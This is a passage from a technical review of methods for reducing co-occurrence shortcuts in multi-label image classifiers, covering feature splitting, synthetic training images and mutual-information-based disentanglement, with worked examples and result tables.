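The second remedy reserves half of the network's features for cases where a label appears without its companion, such as skis without a person.

1. Divide the 2,048 features in the last layer into two halves, xₒ and xₛ. The score for "skis" is then wₒ·xₒ + wₛ·xₛ, where wₒ and wₛ are the weights for each half.
2. If an image shows skis with a person, or no skis, train both halves as usual.
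3. If an image shows skis without a person, replace xₛ with its average over the last ten batches of training images, and block any update through wₛ. Only the first half can then learn from this image.
4. Multiply the loss for "skis" in that image by α = √(images with both / images with skis alone), or by 3 if α is smaller. For skis, α = √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.
5. When the classifier is in use, keep both halves active for every image.

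Step 3 trains the first half to recognise skis when nobody is present. That half can still learn features of people, because images with both labels train both halves. Neither remedy changes the training on images of people without skis, so neither directly discourages false reports of skis.

Singh and colleagues compared the two remedies with simpler ones. One is a weighted loss that counts every exclusive image ten times as much for the biased label. Another removes the 29,332 of 82,783 training images that show a biased pair together. The table gives the average mAP over the 20 biased pairs in COCO-Stuff, along with the results of Kim and colleagues.

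| Method | Exclusive | Co-occurring | Exclusive, repeat | Co-occurring, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Weighted loss | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Remove co-occurring images | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
| Map overlap | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

Feature splitting has the best balance, gaining 4.3 points on exclusive images and losing only 0.2 on co-occurring ones. The two teams' results agree to within two points except for removing co-occurring images, which scored 28.7 on co-occurring images in one team's tests and 59.6 in the other's. Kim and colleagues do not explain this difference. If their figure is right, removing images works about as well as the weighted loss.

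### Where the gain comes from

The average hides large differences between labels. Six sports labels, all with "person" as the companion, account for the entire gain in exclusive mAP.

| Label | Exclusive test images | Standard | Feature splitting | Standard, repeat | Feature splitting, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | 9 | 2.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Baseball glove | 9 | 12.3 | 34.0 | 2.2 | 31.7 |
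| Skateboard | 24 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 21.1 | 42.0 |
| Sports ball | 55 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Tennis racket | 10 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 61.6 |
| Snowboard | 11 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Average of the other 14 labels | 41 to 1,514 each | 28.0 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 27.0 |

The same six labels improved in both studies, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with so few test images. But feature splitting appears to help only when a label almost never appears alone in training. For cups, which appear about equally often with and without a dining table, it lowered the exclusive score from 33.0 to 27.4 and raised the co-occurring score from 68.1 to 70.2. The gap for clocks and buildings also widened, and the repeat found the same for both labels. This may be because step 3 lets the second half learn about cups only from images with tables.

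A better ranking also doesn't always change the yes-or-no answer. Kim and colleagues found that feature splitting corrected 1 of 12 skateboards, 4 of 8 snowboards and 3 of 134 microwaves in exclusive images that their standard classifier got wrong.

They also tested feature splitting and its weighting of rare images separately.

| Training | Exclusive mAP | Co-occurring mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65.0 |
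| Rare-image weights only | 24.0 | 64.8 |
| Feature splitting without the weights | 23.6 | 65.4 |
| Both | 28.1 | 64.8 |

Kim and colleagues call the weights central to the method because it scores below the standard classifier without them. But the weights alone add only 0.1 points, so the gain comes from combining them with feature splitting. The simple weighted loss, which scored 28.5 in the same study, needs no splitting. It uses a weight of 10 for every biased label, while α is at its minimum of 3 for 13 of the 20 biased labels. This may explain why the weighted loss has a larger effect and also reduces performance more on co-occurring images.

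Performance also depends on the number of reserved features. On COCO-Stuff, exclusive mAP was 27.2 with 768 reserved features, 28.1 with 1,024 and 24.8 with 1,280. On DeepFashion, top-3 recall on exclusive images was 12.2 with 1,024 reserved features and at most 4.6 with the other sizes tested. The standard classifier scored 7.0. Kim and colleagues found no clear trend across datasets, so a developer would have to tune the size for each dataset.

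Some evidence suggests that the two halves store different information. In the activation maps both teams examined, the first half tended to highlight the object and the second half its surroundings. Both teams also report that feature splitting lowers the cosine similarity between wₒ and wₛ, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This is weaker evidence because the calculation pairs each feature in one half with an arbitrary feature in the other. Reordering the features in one half would change the similarity without changing any prediction.

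### Unusual scenes and attributes

Singh and colleagues also tested the COCO-Stuff classifiers on UnRel's photographs of unusual scenes, without further training. The standard classifier had a mAP of 42.0, compared with 45.3 for the map overlap method and 52.1 for feature splitting. However, only three of the biased labels appear in UnRel: car, bus and skateboard.

In the repeat, the scores were 43.0, 46.8 and 49.9, and Kim and colleagues broke them down by label. Feature splitting changed the score for cars from 70.0 to 70.8, for buses from 44.4 to 42.2, and for skateboards from 14.5 to 36.7. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the 12 of 1,071 images that contain skateboards. Removing co-occurring images from the training set gave a score of 48.6, close to that of feature splitting.

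The results on attributes are mixed. On DeepFashion, feature splitting raised top-3 recall from 4.9 to 9.2 on exclusive images and from 17.8 to 20.1 on co-occurring ones. Kim and colleagues confirmed the improvement, from 7.0 to 12.2 and from 22.8 to 27.1, but the simple weighted loss did better in their study, reaching 29.5 and 43.6.

Part of these gains may come from measuring them with top-3 recall. Giving more weight to images that contain an attribute can raise its score on every image, so that it enters the top three more often, and the attribute's recall does not count false positives. Other attributes can then drop out of the top three, and the weighted loss did have the lowest recall over all 250 attributes, 23.3 compared with 23.8 to 24.3 for the other methods.

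On Animals with Attributes, feature splitting raised exclusive mAP from 19.4 to 20.8 in the original study. In the repeat, exclusive mAP fell from 19.5 to 19.2 and co-occurring mAP fell from 69.0 to 68.6. The original gain came entirely from two attributes, "tree" and "longleg", and both got worse in the repeat. Attributes in this dataset often appear without the attributes they are paired with, so a method that mainly helps with very rare combinations has little to improve. For example, 12,865 training images have "plains" without "stalker", and 3,793 have both.

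### Generating the missing combinations

Weighting 29 ski images more heavily adds no new views of skis. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) generate new images for the same biased labels. Erasing the skier from a photograph can leave the skis floating in the air, and asking an image generator for "skis" often produces a picture unlike those in COCO. Their method, DecoupleGen, avoids both problems in four steps.

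1. Fine-tune an image generator on one real photograph that shows the pair, so that a new word comes to stand for its background.
2. Prompt the generator for the target object with that background, either alone or with a different companion, such as a dog instead of a person.
3. Use a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, to discard images that lack the target or still show the usual companion.
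4. Train the classifier on the real images and the remaining generated ones, about 96,000 in total for COCO-Stuff.

Liang and colleagues report a 5.4% improvement over the standard classifier on COCO. They also tested whether generated images help simply by enlarging the training set, using NICO, a collection in which each image has one object label and one of six contexts, such as a type of background. Adding 229,000 images generated by DecoupleGen raised accuracy on the worst object-context combination from 35.0% to 49.2%. The same number of images generated from plain text prompts gave 33.5%, so adding images is not enough. An earlier generation method also reached 49.2%, with slightly lower overall accuracy.

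The filter in step 3 may weaken the method on COCO-Stuff. If the segmentation model fails to recognise skis without people, the filter will discard some of the images that would help the classifier most.

### Training on edited chest X-rays

Cooke and colleagues used the image editor from their stress test to create training data. They generated 10,000 normal chest X-rays and made two edited versions of each X-ray for each of eight findings, for a total of 170,000 scans. They trained a classifier on 136,000 of these and real scans from 20,000 NIH patients.

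The image editor often adds findings that nobody requested, so the team labeled each of these with the rate at which radiologists had found it in the edited scans. For example, every scan edited to show fluid in the lungs received the label 0.92 for an enlarged heart. These labels are right on average but not for each scan.

The table compares this classifier's AUC with that of the public TorchXRayVision classifier trained only on NIH scans. The first number in each pair is for the public classifier.

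| Finding | NIH | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 | Not labelled |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

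The gains were 3 to 19 points on held-out NIH scans and mostly smaller at the other hospitals. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC rose for five of the six findings, with the largest gain, 21 points, for hernias. MIMIC-CXR isn't a fully independent test, because the editor is built on a generator trained on its scans.

These gains don't show that the classifier improved because it stopped using shortcuts. The two largest NIH gains were for hernias (191 scans) and fluid in the lungs (268 scans), the rarest findings in the NIH data that Cooke and colleagues describe. The synthetic training set adds about 16,000 edited scans of each, which could improve recognition even if every shortcut remained. The public classifier's training may also have differed in other ways. A better comparison would be to train the same network on the same number of edited scans, but with findings appearing together as often as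 they do in the NIH data.

The team also repeated its stress test on the new classifier. Adding one finding to a scan now changed most other predictions far less, although the classifier still overpredicted pneumonia after a mass was added and enlarged hearts after fluid was added to the lungs. This is more direct evidence that the shortcuts weakened. However, the same editor produced the training and test scans, so the classifier may have learned only to handle that editor's changes.

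### The reverse shortcut

The edited scans also created a new shortcut, in which one finding lowers the predictions for others. For each normal scan, the synthetic set contains 16 edited scans, two with an added hernia, so about 12% of all the scans show a hernia. But the editor adds one requested finding at a time and seldom adds a hernia by accident, so almost none of the scans with an added mass also show a hernia. In training, the classifier can lower its loss by reducing its hernia prediction whenever it detects a mass. It could then miss a hernia in a patient who has both.

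Cooke and colleagues describe this effect as slight and suggest adding several findings to the same scan or recalibrating the classifier during training. With six findings, an editor could randomly add or omit each one, which gives 64 combinations and makes the requested findings independent. Some findings would still be correlated in the edited scans because the editor adds enlarged hearts by accident.

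### Grouping labels by how often they appear together

*Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* groups labels by co-occurrence, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues grouped attributes by meaning. Its method, ML-VPT, keeps a pretrained image transformer fixed and trains a small number of extra input vectors, called prompt tokens, along with the parts that turn their outputs into predictions. This trains about 1 million parameters, compared with 87 million for retraining the whole network.

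1. Cluster the labels twice, into five groups that often appear together, such as "traffic light", "stop sign" and "car", and five groups that seldom do, such as "skateboard", "skis" and "refrigerator".
2. Give each group three prompt tokens, which collect information from the image. A mask prevents tokens from different groups from exchanging information.
3. For each label, pass its group's token outputs through small networks called experts and combine the results, with weights that depend on the image.
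4. Average the two predictions for each label, one from each kind of group.

The first kind of group is meant to capture useful co-occurrence, and the second to force the network to learn what distinguishes each label. But the mask still lets each token use the whole image. A person on a snowy slope is strong evidence for skis over a refrigerator, so a token for the second kind of group can still learn the shortcut. Even if it doesn't, averaging the two predictions may not correct the error. If the predictions for absent skis are 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.55, and the classifier still predicts skis at a threshold of 0.5.

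On COCO, ML-VPT reached an mAP of 87.5, compared with 86.1 for ordinary prompt tuning of the same network, and it also improved mAP on three other standard benchmarks. Each kind of group helped on its own, and using both helped more. These benchmarks do not separate images with and without a label's usual companion, so a higher score does not show that the shortcut is weaker. The only evidence about co-occurrence errors comes from a few chosen pictures, such as the bathroom without a sink. Zhu and colleagues suggest a more systematic check for classifiers in general, which is to measure how stable each label's prediction is when only the background changes.

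## What independence between attributes can mean

Feature splitting reserves part of a network for a label, but its loss does not measure how much the evidence behind two labels overlaps. Methods based on mutual information measure this overlap. They give each attribute a subspace, its own part of the network's internal representation, and predict the attribute from that subspace alone. The goal is disentanglement, where each subspace carries evidence for only one attribute. Training for disentanglement requires a definition of independence, and the obvious definition fails when the attributes are correlated.

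### Mutual information

The mutual information (MI) between two variables X and Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For discrete variables it is a sum over all pairs of values:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known.

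In the earlier example of 1,000 faces, smiles and glasses each appear on 500 faces, and 450 faces show both. If we know nothing about a face, our uncertainty about glasses is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Glasses appear on 90% of smiling faces and 10% of the others, so knowing whether a face is smiling reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the two attributes is the difference, 0.53 bits.

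Conditional mutual information (CMI) applies the same formula separately for each value of a third variable Z and averages the results:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x, y | z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

The conditional mutual information (CMI) between X and Y given Z is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. As an example, Funke and colleagues note that countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person. Wealth largely explains this, so the CMI between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates given wealth is smaller than their mutual information.

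Conditioning can also increase the dependence. In the two small tables near the start of this reference, the labels that are equal for one input and different for the other have an MI of zero but a CMI of one bit given the input. For the labels that follow a shared rule, conditioning on the rule's answer reduces the dependence from 0.32 bits to zero.

### Why independent subspaces lose information

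Let s₁ and s₂ be two attributes, such as smiling and glasses, and let z₁ and z₂ be their subspaces. A developer can demand that the subspaces be independent outright:

I(z₁; z₂) = 0

The alternative is to demand independence once either attribute is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

The known attributes come from the training annotations. In use, the classifier still receives only the image.

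Funke and colleagues prove that unconditional independence between subspaces conflicts with accurate prediction when the attributes are correlated. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(zₖ; sₖ) < H(sₖ) for at least one k, which means that subspace zₖ lacks some of the information about its own attribute. Their proof compares quantities that involve all four variables, but there is a shorter proof for discrete attributes.

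1. Suppose that neither subspace loses information, so that I(z₁; s₁) = H(s₁) and I(z₂; s₂) = H(s₂).
2. Then H(s₁ | z₁) = 0 and H(s₂ | z₂) = 0. Each subspace leaves no uncertainty about its attribute, so s₁ is a function of z₁ and s₂ is a function of z₂.
3. Functions of independent variables are independent. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, then so are s₁ and s₂.
4. This contradicts I(s₁; s₂) > 0, so at least one subspace must lose information.

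Step 2 needs discrete attributes, because zero entropy does not pin down the value of a continuous variable.

The loss in accuracy can be large. Suppose the smile subspace identifies smiling perfectly. The glasses subspace must then be independent of smiling, so a classifier that uses only the glasses subspace must predict glasses equally often on smiling and unsmiling faces. If it predicts glasses on 250 of the 500 smiling faces, it misses at least 200 of the 450 that wear them. If it also predicts glasses on 250 unsmiling faces, at least 200 of those predictions are false, because only 50 unsmiling faces have glasses. Its accuracy for glasses is therefore at most 60%, and no other prediction rate improves on that. Predicting glasses on every smiling face and no unsmiling face would be 90% accurate.

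The proposition is less informative when attributes are blurred or partly hidden. No subspace can then hold all the information about its attribute, so the inequality is true whether or not training enforces independence. We have to calculate the loss for a particular case, as in the regression below, to find out how much of it comes from enforcing independence.

Training without labels runs into a related problem. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) studied 4,260 models trained with methods that favour independent factors. When the true factors were correlated, the models failed to separate them. The proposition shows that labelling every attribute doesn't remove the conflict.

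### What conditioning removes

Funke and colleagues explain the conditional demand with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

z₁ ← s₁ ← c → s₂ → z₂

Here c is a common cause of both attributes. For example, some of the photographs might come from an optician's advertisements, in which the models smile and wear glasses. The smile subspace then carries information about the glasses subspace, but only along the path through c. Knowing whether the person wears glasses blocks that path. The smile subspace may still help us guess whether the picture is an advertisement, but that no longer helps us predict anything about the glasses subspace.

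Knowing either attribute blocks the path even when the two have no common cause. For example, if smiling directly affected whether people wore glasses, the path would be z₁ ← s₁ → s₂ → z₂. Whether a classifier should ignore such a direct effect is a separate question.

If z₂ fully determines s₂, the dependence between the subspaces splits into two parts:

I(z₁; z₂) = I(z₁; s₂) + I(z₁; z₂ | s₂)

I(z₁; s₂) is the information that the smile subspace carries about glasses. It is at least 0.53 bits if that subspace identifies smiles correctly, because smiles and glasses share that much information in the data. I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) is the remaining information the two subspaces share, which the glasses label does not account for. Minimising MI penalises both terms, while minimising CMI given s₂ penalises only the second.

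The objective has to enforce independence between the subspaces conditional on each attribute separately, because conditioning on only one can miss a dependence. Suppose a network copies the smile attribute into both subspaces. Given the smile label, both subspaces are constant, so I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and the copying goes undetected. Given the glasses label, the two subspaces still vary together, and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) is 0.47 bits, which reveals that smile information has contaminated the glasses subspace.

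### A regression with two attributes

Funke and colleagues compare the objectives on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Two continuous attributes, s₁ and s₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and a training correlation of 0.8. The classifier's place is taken by a linear regression, which estimates them from two noisy measurements:

x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂

The noise terms are independent. The paper gives their variance as 0.01, but its results follow from a variance of 0.1, which is used here. The score is the share of variance explained. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error because each attribute has variance 1.

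The problem is simpler in terms of the sum (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the difference (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated. In training, the sum has variance 1.8 and the difference 0.2. The noise adds 0.1 to each, so the measured variances are 1.9 and 0.3.

**Supervised loss only.** The best estimate multiplies the measured sum by 1.8/1.9 = 0.947 and the measured difference by 0.2/0.3 = 0.667. In terms of the original measurements,

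ŝ₁ = 0.807x₁ + 0.140x₂

The estimate of s₁ uses x₂ because the correlation helps offset the noise in x₁. The mean squared errors for the sum and the difference are 0.0947 and 0.0667. Their average is 0.081, so the regression explains 91.9% of the variance.

After the correlation falls to 0, the sum and the difference both have variance 1. A multiplier m gives an error of (1 − m)² + 0.1m², which is 0.093 for the sum and 0.156 for the difference. The average error is 0.124, so the variance explained falls to 87.6%.

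**With MI minimised.** Gaussian variables are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. The best uncorrelated subspaces divide the measured sum and difference by their standard deviations, √1.9 and √0.3, and then convert the results back:

z₁ = 1.276x₁ − 0.550x₂ and z₂ = 1.276x₂ − 0.550x₁

Each subspace has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.836 with its attribute, so the best readout multiplies it by 0.836 and explains 0.836², or 69.8%, of the variance in training. In this solution, the multipliers for the sum and the difference are 0.606 and 1.525. After the shift, the errors for the sum and the difference are 0.192 and 0.509. Their average is 0.350, so the readout then explains 65.0% of the variance.

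**With CMI minimised.** Write the subspaces as z₁ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and z₂ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Once s₁ is known, the remaining variance of s₂ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the noise in x₂ raises this to 0.46. The two halves of the conditional demand become

0.10a₁b₁ + 0.46a₂b₂ = 0

0.46a₁b₁ + 0.10a₂b₂ = 0

These equations hold only if a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are both zero, so no measurement can contribute to both subspaces. If neither subspace is empty, either z₁ uses x₁ and z₂ uses x₂, or the two are swapped. The swapped version explains only 0.8²/1.1 = 58.2% of the variance, so minimizing the supervised loss gives z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂.

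The measurement x₁ has variance 1.1, so the best readout is ŝ₁ = x₁/1.1. Its error is (1 − 0.909)² + 0.1 × 0.909² = 0.091, so it explains 90.9% of the variance in s₁. Funke and colleagues print this solution without the factor of 1/1.1, which would give 90.0%. Since ŝ₁ doesn't use x₂, the result is the same at every correlation.

| | Supervised only | MI minimised | CMI minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
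| Variance explained, training correlation 0.8 | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Variance explained, test correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| Correlation between the predictions, training | 0.85 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the predictions, test | 0.34 | −0.73 | 0 |

Minimising CMI lowers performance by one point in training and raises it by 3.3 points after the shift, so it is worthwhile only if the correlation falls far enough. At a test correlation of r, the supervised solution has an error of 0.124 − 0.054r, which makes it the better choice when r is above 0.61. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the supervised solution explains 83.3% of the variance.

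Minimising MI also has the problem that the subspaces are independent only under the training correlation, as the last two rows of the table show. The subtraction that cancels a correlation of 0.8 creates a correlation of −0.73 when the attributes are uncorrelated. The supervised predictions have the opposite fault, since they are more strongly correlated than the attributes in both cases.

The size of the benefit also depends on the noise. With the printed variance of 0.01, the supervised solution would explain 99.0% in training and 98.9% after the shift, so minimising CMI would gain less than 0.1 points. This matches the earlier blurred-face example, where co-occurrence changed the answer only when the visual evidence was weak.

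### Labels for the attributes

Enforcing conditional independence requires labels for the attributes being conditioned on, which Funke and colleagues list as a limitation. Their method for images also requires discrete attributes, because it shuffles subspaces among images with the same attribute value.

Other variables can sometimes replace the labels as the ones to condition on. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that act on a sequence of images, where the true attributes are usually unknown. Their method conditions on a feature's own past values and the agent's past actions. Conditioning on the actions alone would not be enough, because several features influence them, and conditioning on a common effect can make its causes dependent. For instance, if a collection contains only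 faces with a smile or glasses, every unsmiling face in it has glasses, even if the two attributes are unrelated in the population. Photographs collected separately have no past values or actions to condition on, so this method doesn't carry over directly to most multi-label datasets.

### Other influences on both subspaces

In the causal graph, the subspaces are linked only through the attributes. Lighting, viewpoint and blur can break this assumption by affecting the evidence for several attributes at once.

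In the regression, suppose that lighting affects both measurements, giving the noise terms a covariance of 0.05. Reading each attribute from its own measurement still explains 90.9% of the variance at any correlation, but it no longer meets the conditional independence requirement, because z₁ and z₂ have a covariance of 0.05 once s₁ is known. The solution z₁ = x₁ − 0.09x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − 0.09x₁ does meet it, and explains 90.1% in training and 90.5% after the shift. The requirement now rules out the better solution, though the loss in explained variance is less than one percentage point.

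Variation within an attribute can have a similar effect. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of recognising activities and users from motion sensors. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and one user may rarely walk briskly. Even when we know that someone is walking, how they walk tells us something about who they are. In the causal graph, a second common cause links the style of walking to the user, and conditioning on "walking" does not block that path.

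Hu and Chen call such varieties modes. They prove that if the modes of one attribute are correlated with another attribute, requiring I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 makes z₁ lose information about the modes or z₂ lose information about its own attribute. The proof resembles that of Funke and colleagues, with the attribute held fixed. Hu and Chen therefore estimate the modes by clustering and condition on them instead of s₁.

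Losing the modes need not hurt the classifier. If a subspace recorded only "walking", it would lose the style, but the classifier could still give the right answer. Hu and Chen argue that the style helps in practice because brisk walking resembles running, so a network that can tell the two apart makes fewer mistakes.

They test this on artificial data with four attributes, two of which have three modes for each value. These modes alternate along a line, at 0, 2 and 4 for one value and at 1, 3 and 5 for the other. The table gives the accuracy after the training correlations disappear.

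| Training | Attribute with modes | Attribute without modes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 75.7% | 99.8% |
| CMI given the attributes | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CMI given the true modes | 96.6% | 99.9% or more |

Conditioning on the attributes reduced both accuracies to chance level, even for an attribute that a supervised model recognised almost perfectly. The theorem does not make this collapse inevitable, because the attributes in these data are nearly always recognisable, and subspaces that stored only their values would nearly satisfy the requirement and make few errors. Difficulties in training must therefore explain much of the result. The result shows that the conditional objective can fail badly when its premises are false, but not that every method of enforcing it would fail.

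### Missing combinations

The training data must also contain every combination of the attributes. Suppose COCO-Stuff had no pictures of skis without a person. A subspace that detected skis only when it also detected a person would give the same answers as a true ski detector on every clear training picture. The supervised loss and both halves of the conditional demand would be the same for the two detectors. The difference would appear only in use, when the subspace missed all skis pictured without a person.

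Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, propose a weaker requirement than independence, which is that any value of one part of the representation can occur with any value of another. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so the representation should allow that combination. This requirement allows the attributes to be correlated and needs no labels.

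No dataset could contain all 2⁸⁰ combinations of COCO's 80 labels, but there are only 3,160 pairs, so Roth and colleagues apply their requirement to pairs. They also assume that the values are bounded. Without bounds, the requirement may rule nothing out. In the Gaussian regression, every pair of values is possible for all three solutions in the table, so all three meet the requirement, including the supervised one that mixes the two measurements.

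### Attributes that always appear together

If two attributes always have the same value in training, no objective of this kind can determine which subspace belongs to which attribute. Suppose every smiling face wears glasses and no other face does, so that s₁ = s₂. Let z₁ contain the evidence from the mouth and z₂ the evidence from the eyes. The objective cannot distinguish this assignment from the swapped one, in which the "smile" output uses the eyes and the "glasses" output uses the mouth.

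- The supervised loss stays the same, because the two labels are identical and each subspace predicts one as well as the other.
- The conditional demand stays the same, because I(z₁; z₂ | s) = I(z₂; z₁ | s).
- The MI between the subspaces stays the same for the same reason.

The two versions differ only on faces that show one attribute without the other. On those faces, the swapped version gets both answers wrong.

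In the regression, the difference between the correct and swapped subspaces disappears as the training correlation rises. The correct subspaces always explain 90.9% of the variance, while the swapped ones explain r²/1.1 at a training correlation of r. This is 58.2% at a correlation of 0.8, 89.1% at 0.99, and 90.9% at 1. If training at a correlation of 1 produced the swapped version and the correlation then fell to 0, its mean squared error would be 1.91, compared with 1 for always guessing the average.

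Choosing between such solutions requires information from outside the training set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes training images in which cows always appear on grass and camels always on sand. One classifier could sort them perfectly by animal and another by background. A single labeled image of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right. The paper's method therefore trains several different classifiers, then uses a small amount of extra supervision to choose one.

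A high but imperfect correlation does not always show which feature to rely on either. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) gives an example in which a label and two features, A and B, each take the value −1 or 1. Feature A matches the label in 90% of cases in both of two settings, while feature B always matches it in one setting and never in the other. Of the 16 possible rules for predicting the label, only following feature A beats chance in both settings. If the features swapped roles, only following feature B would work. The paper proves that no rule beats chance across both families of settings, so a developer needs to know which feature will remain reliable.

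### Independent predictions, features and image regions

Independence between predictions is a weaker requirement than independence between the subspaces they are read from. A glasses subspace might contain information about both smiles and glasses, while its readout uses only the information about glasses. The predictions would then be as robust as those of a perfectly separated network, even though the subspaces violate conditional independence.

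Research on concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes and then use them to reach a final answer, measures dependence between predictions against the dependence between the true labels. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the interconcept leakage between attributes i and j as

max(0, I(ŝᵢ; ŝⱼ) / √(H(ŝᵢ)H(ŝⱼ)) − I(sᵢ; sⱼ) / √(H(sᵢ)H(sⱼ)))

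Perfect predictions score zero even when the attributes are correlated. A network that predicts glasses exactly when the person is smiling scores 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

This measure can miss a shortcut when the classifier makes errors. Suppose the glasses output always matches the true smile label, while the smile output is wrong on a random tenth of faces. The two outputs then agree on 90% of faces, just as the labels do, and the leakage is zero. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a definition that would detect this contrived case. It compares how much information one attribute's representation carries about another attribute's true label with how much information the two labels share. Here the glasses output carries 1 bit about smiling, while the glasses label carries 0.53 bits.

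A low average can also hide a shortcut between two attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average interconcept leakage between 0.00 and 0.04 for four kinds of concept-based model, each from a single training run. A dataset with 112 attributes, such as the bird photographs that Parisini and colleagues use, has 6,216 pairs of attributes, so one pair with a leakage of 0.47 would add less than 0.0001 to the average.

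The yes-or-no answers are even less informative. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both identified every attribute correctly in pictures of simple shapes. When they replaced the predicted attributes with the true ones, one network's final answers were as accurate as its design allowed, while the other's fell 67 points short. The second network's final stage relied on extra information in the exact probabilities, which rounding to yes or no would remove.

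Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because a list of attributes is often incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles but its list does not include "scales", its representations need to carry that information in some other way. This argument is about the final task, and it doesn't justify using smiles to predict glasses when their correlation may change.

Independence between image regions is the locality requirement described earlier, which limits the pixels a prediction may use. Raman and colleagues defend it by arguing that changes outside an attribute's region do not affect whether the attribute is present. Predictions that meet this requirement can still be correlated because the attributes themselves are correlated. The subspaces can also remain dependent given an attribute if the same lighting affects both regions.

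When two attributes always appear together, the swapped network and the correct one get the same score on every statistical measure, but knowing which image region each attribute occupies can tell them apart. The swapped network uses the mouth to predict glasses, so covering the mouth would change its prediction for glasses. This test works only for attributes with separate locations.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, generalise the idea and define factors by how they affect the observed data instead of how often they occur. Glasses change the pixels around the eyes and a smile changes those around the mouth, however often the two appear together. The paper proposes several such criteria and proves that each can identify the underlying subspaces under its own assumptions, even when the factors are statistically dependent.

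## Mutual-information methods and their results

Developers can calculate the mutual information between two yes-or-no labels by counting images. But a subspace usually holds several continuous numbers, and the mutual information between two such subspaces has no simple formula unless their joint distribution is known. Developers therefore train a second network to estimate the dependence, or look for an objective that avoids estimating it.

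### Estimating mutual information with a second network

The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) trains a "critic" network T, which gives a score to each pair of subspaces. Real pairs come from the same image. Shuffled pairs combine subspaces from different images, which makes them independent. For any critic, in bits,

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log₂(average of 2ᵀ over shuffled pairs)

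In the example of the 1,000 faces, suppose one subspace records only whether the person smiles and the other only whether they wear glasses. The two agree in 90% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. A critic that scores agreement at 0.85 and disagreement at −2.32 gives a bound of 0.53 bits, which is the true value. A critic that scores every pair at 0 gives a bound of 0 bits, which is valid but uninformative.

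This makes a lower bound risky to minimise. An encoder, the network that turns an image into subspaces, can reduce the bound either by removing the dependence or storing it in a form the critic does not detect. Funke and colleagues point out that most estimators of this type are lower bounds and that researchers have minimised them anyway.

These estimators also become less reliable as mutual information grows. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) found that they have either a large bias or a large variance when mutual information is high. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proved that under some conditions the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In the paper's experiments, existing estimators also violated basic properties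 of mutual information, such as additivity across independent pairs of variables. These faults matter most early in training, when the subspaces may still share a lot of information.

*CLUB* (2020) introduced an upper bound, which is safer to minimise:

I(z₁; z₂) ≤ (average of log₂ p(z₂ | z₁) over real pairs) − (average of log₂ p(z₂ | z₁) over shuffled pairs)

For the faces, p(z₂ | z₁) is 0.9 when z₁ and z₂ agree and 0.1 when they differ. The bound is −0.47 + 1.74 = 1.27 bits, more than twice the true mutual information. This overestimate is acceptable in training because pushing the bound to zero also pushes the mutual information to zero.

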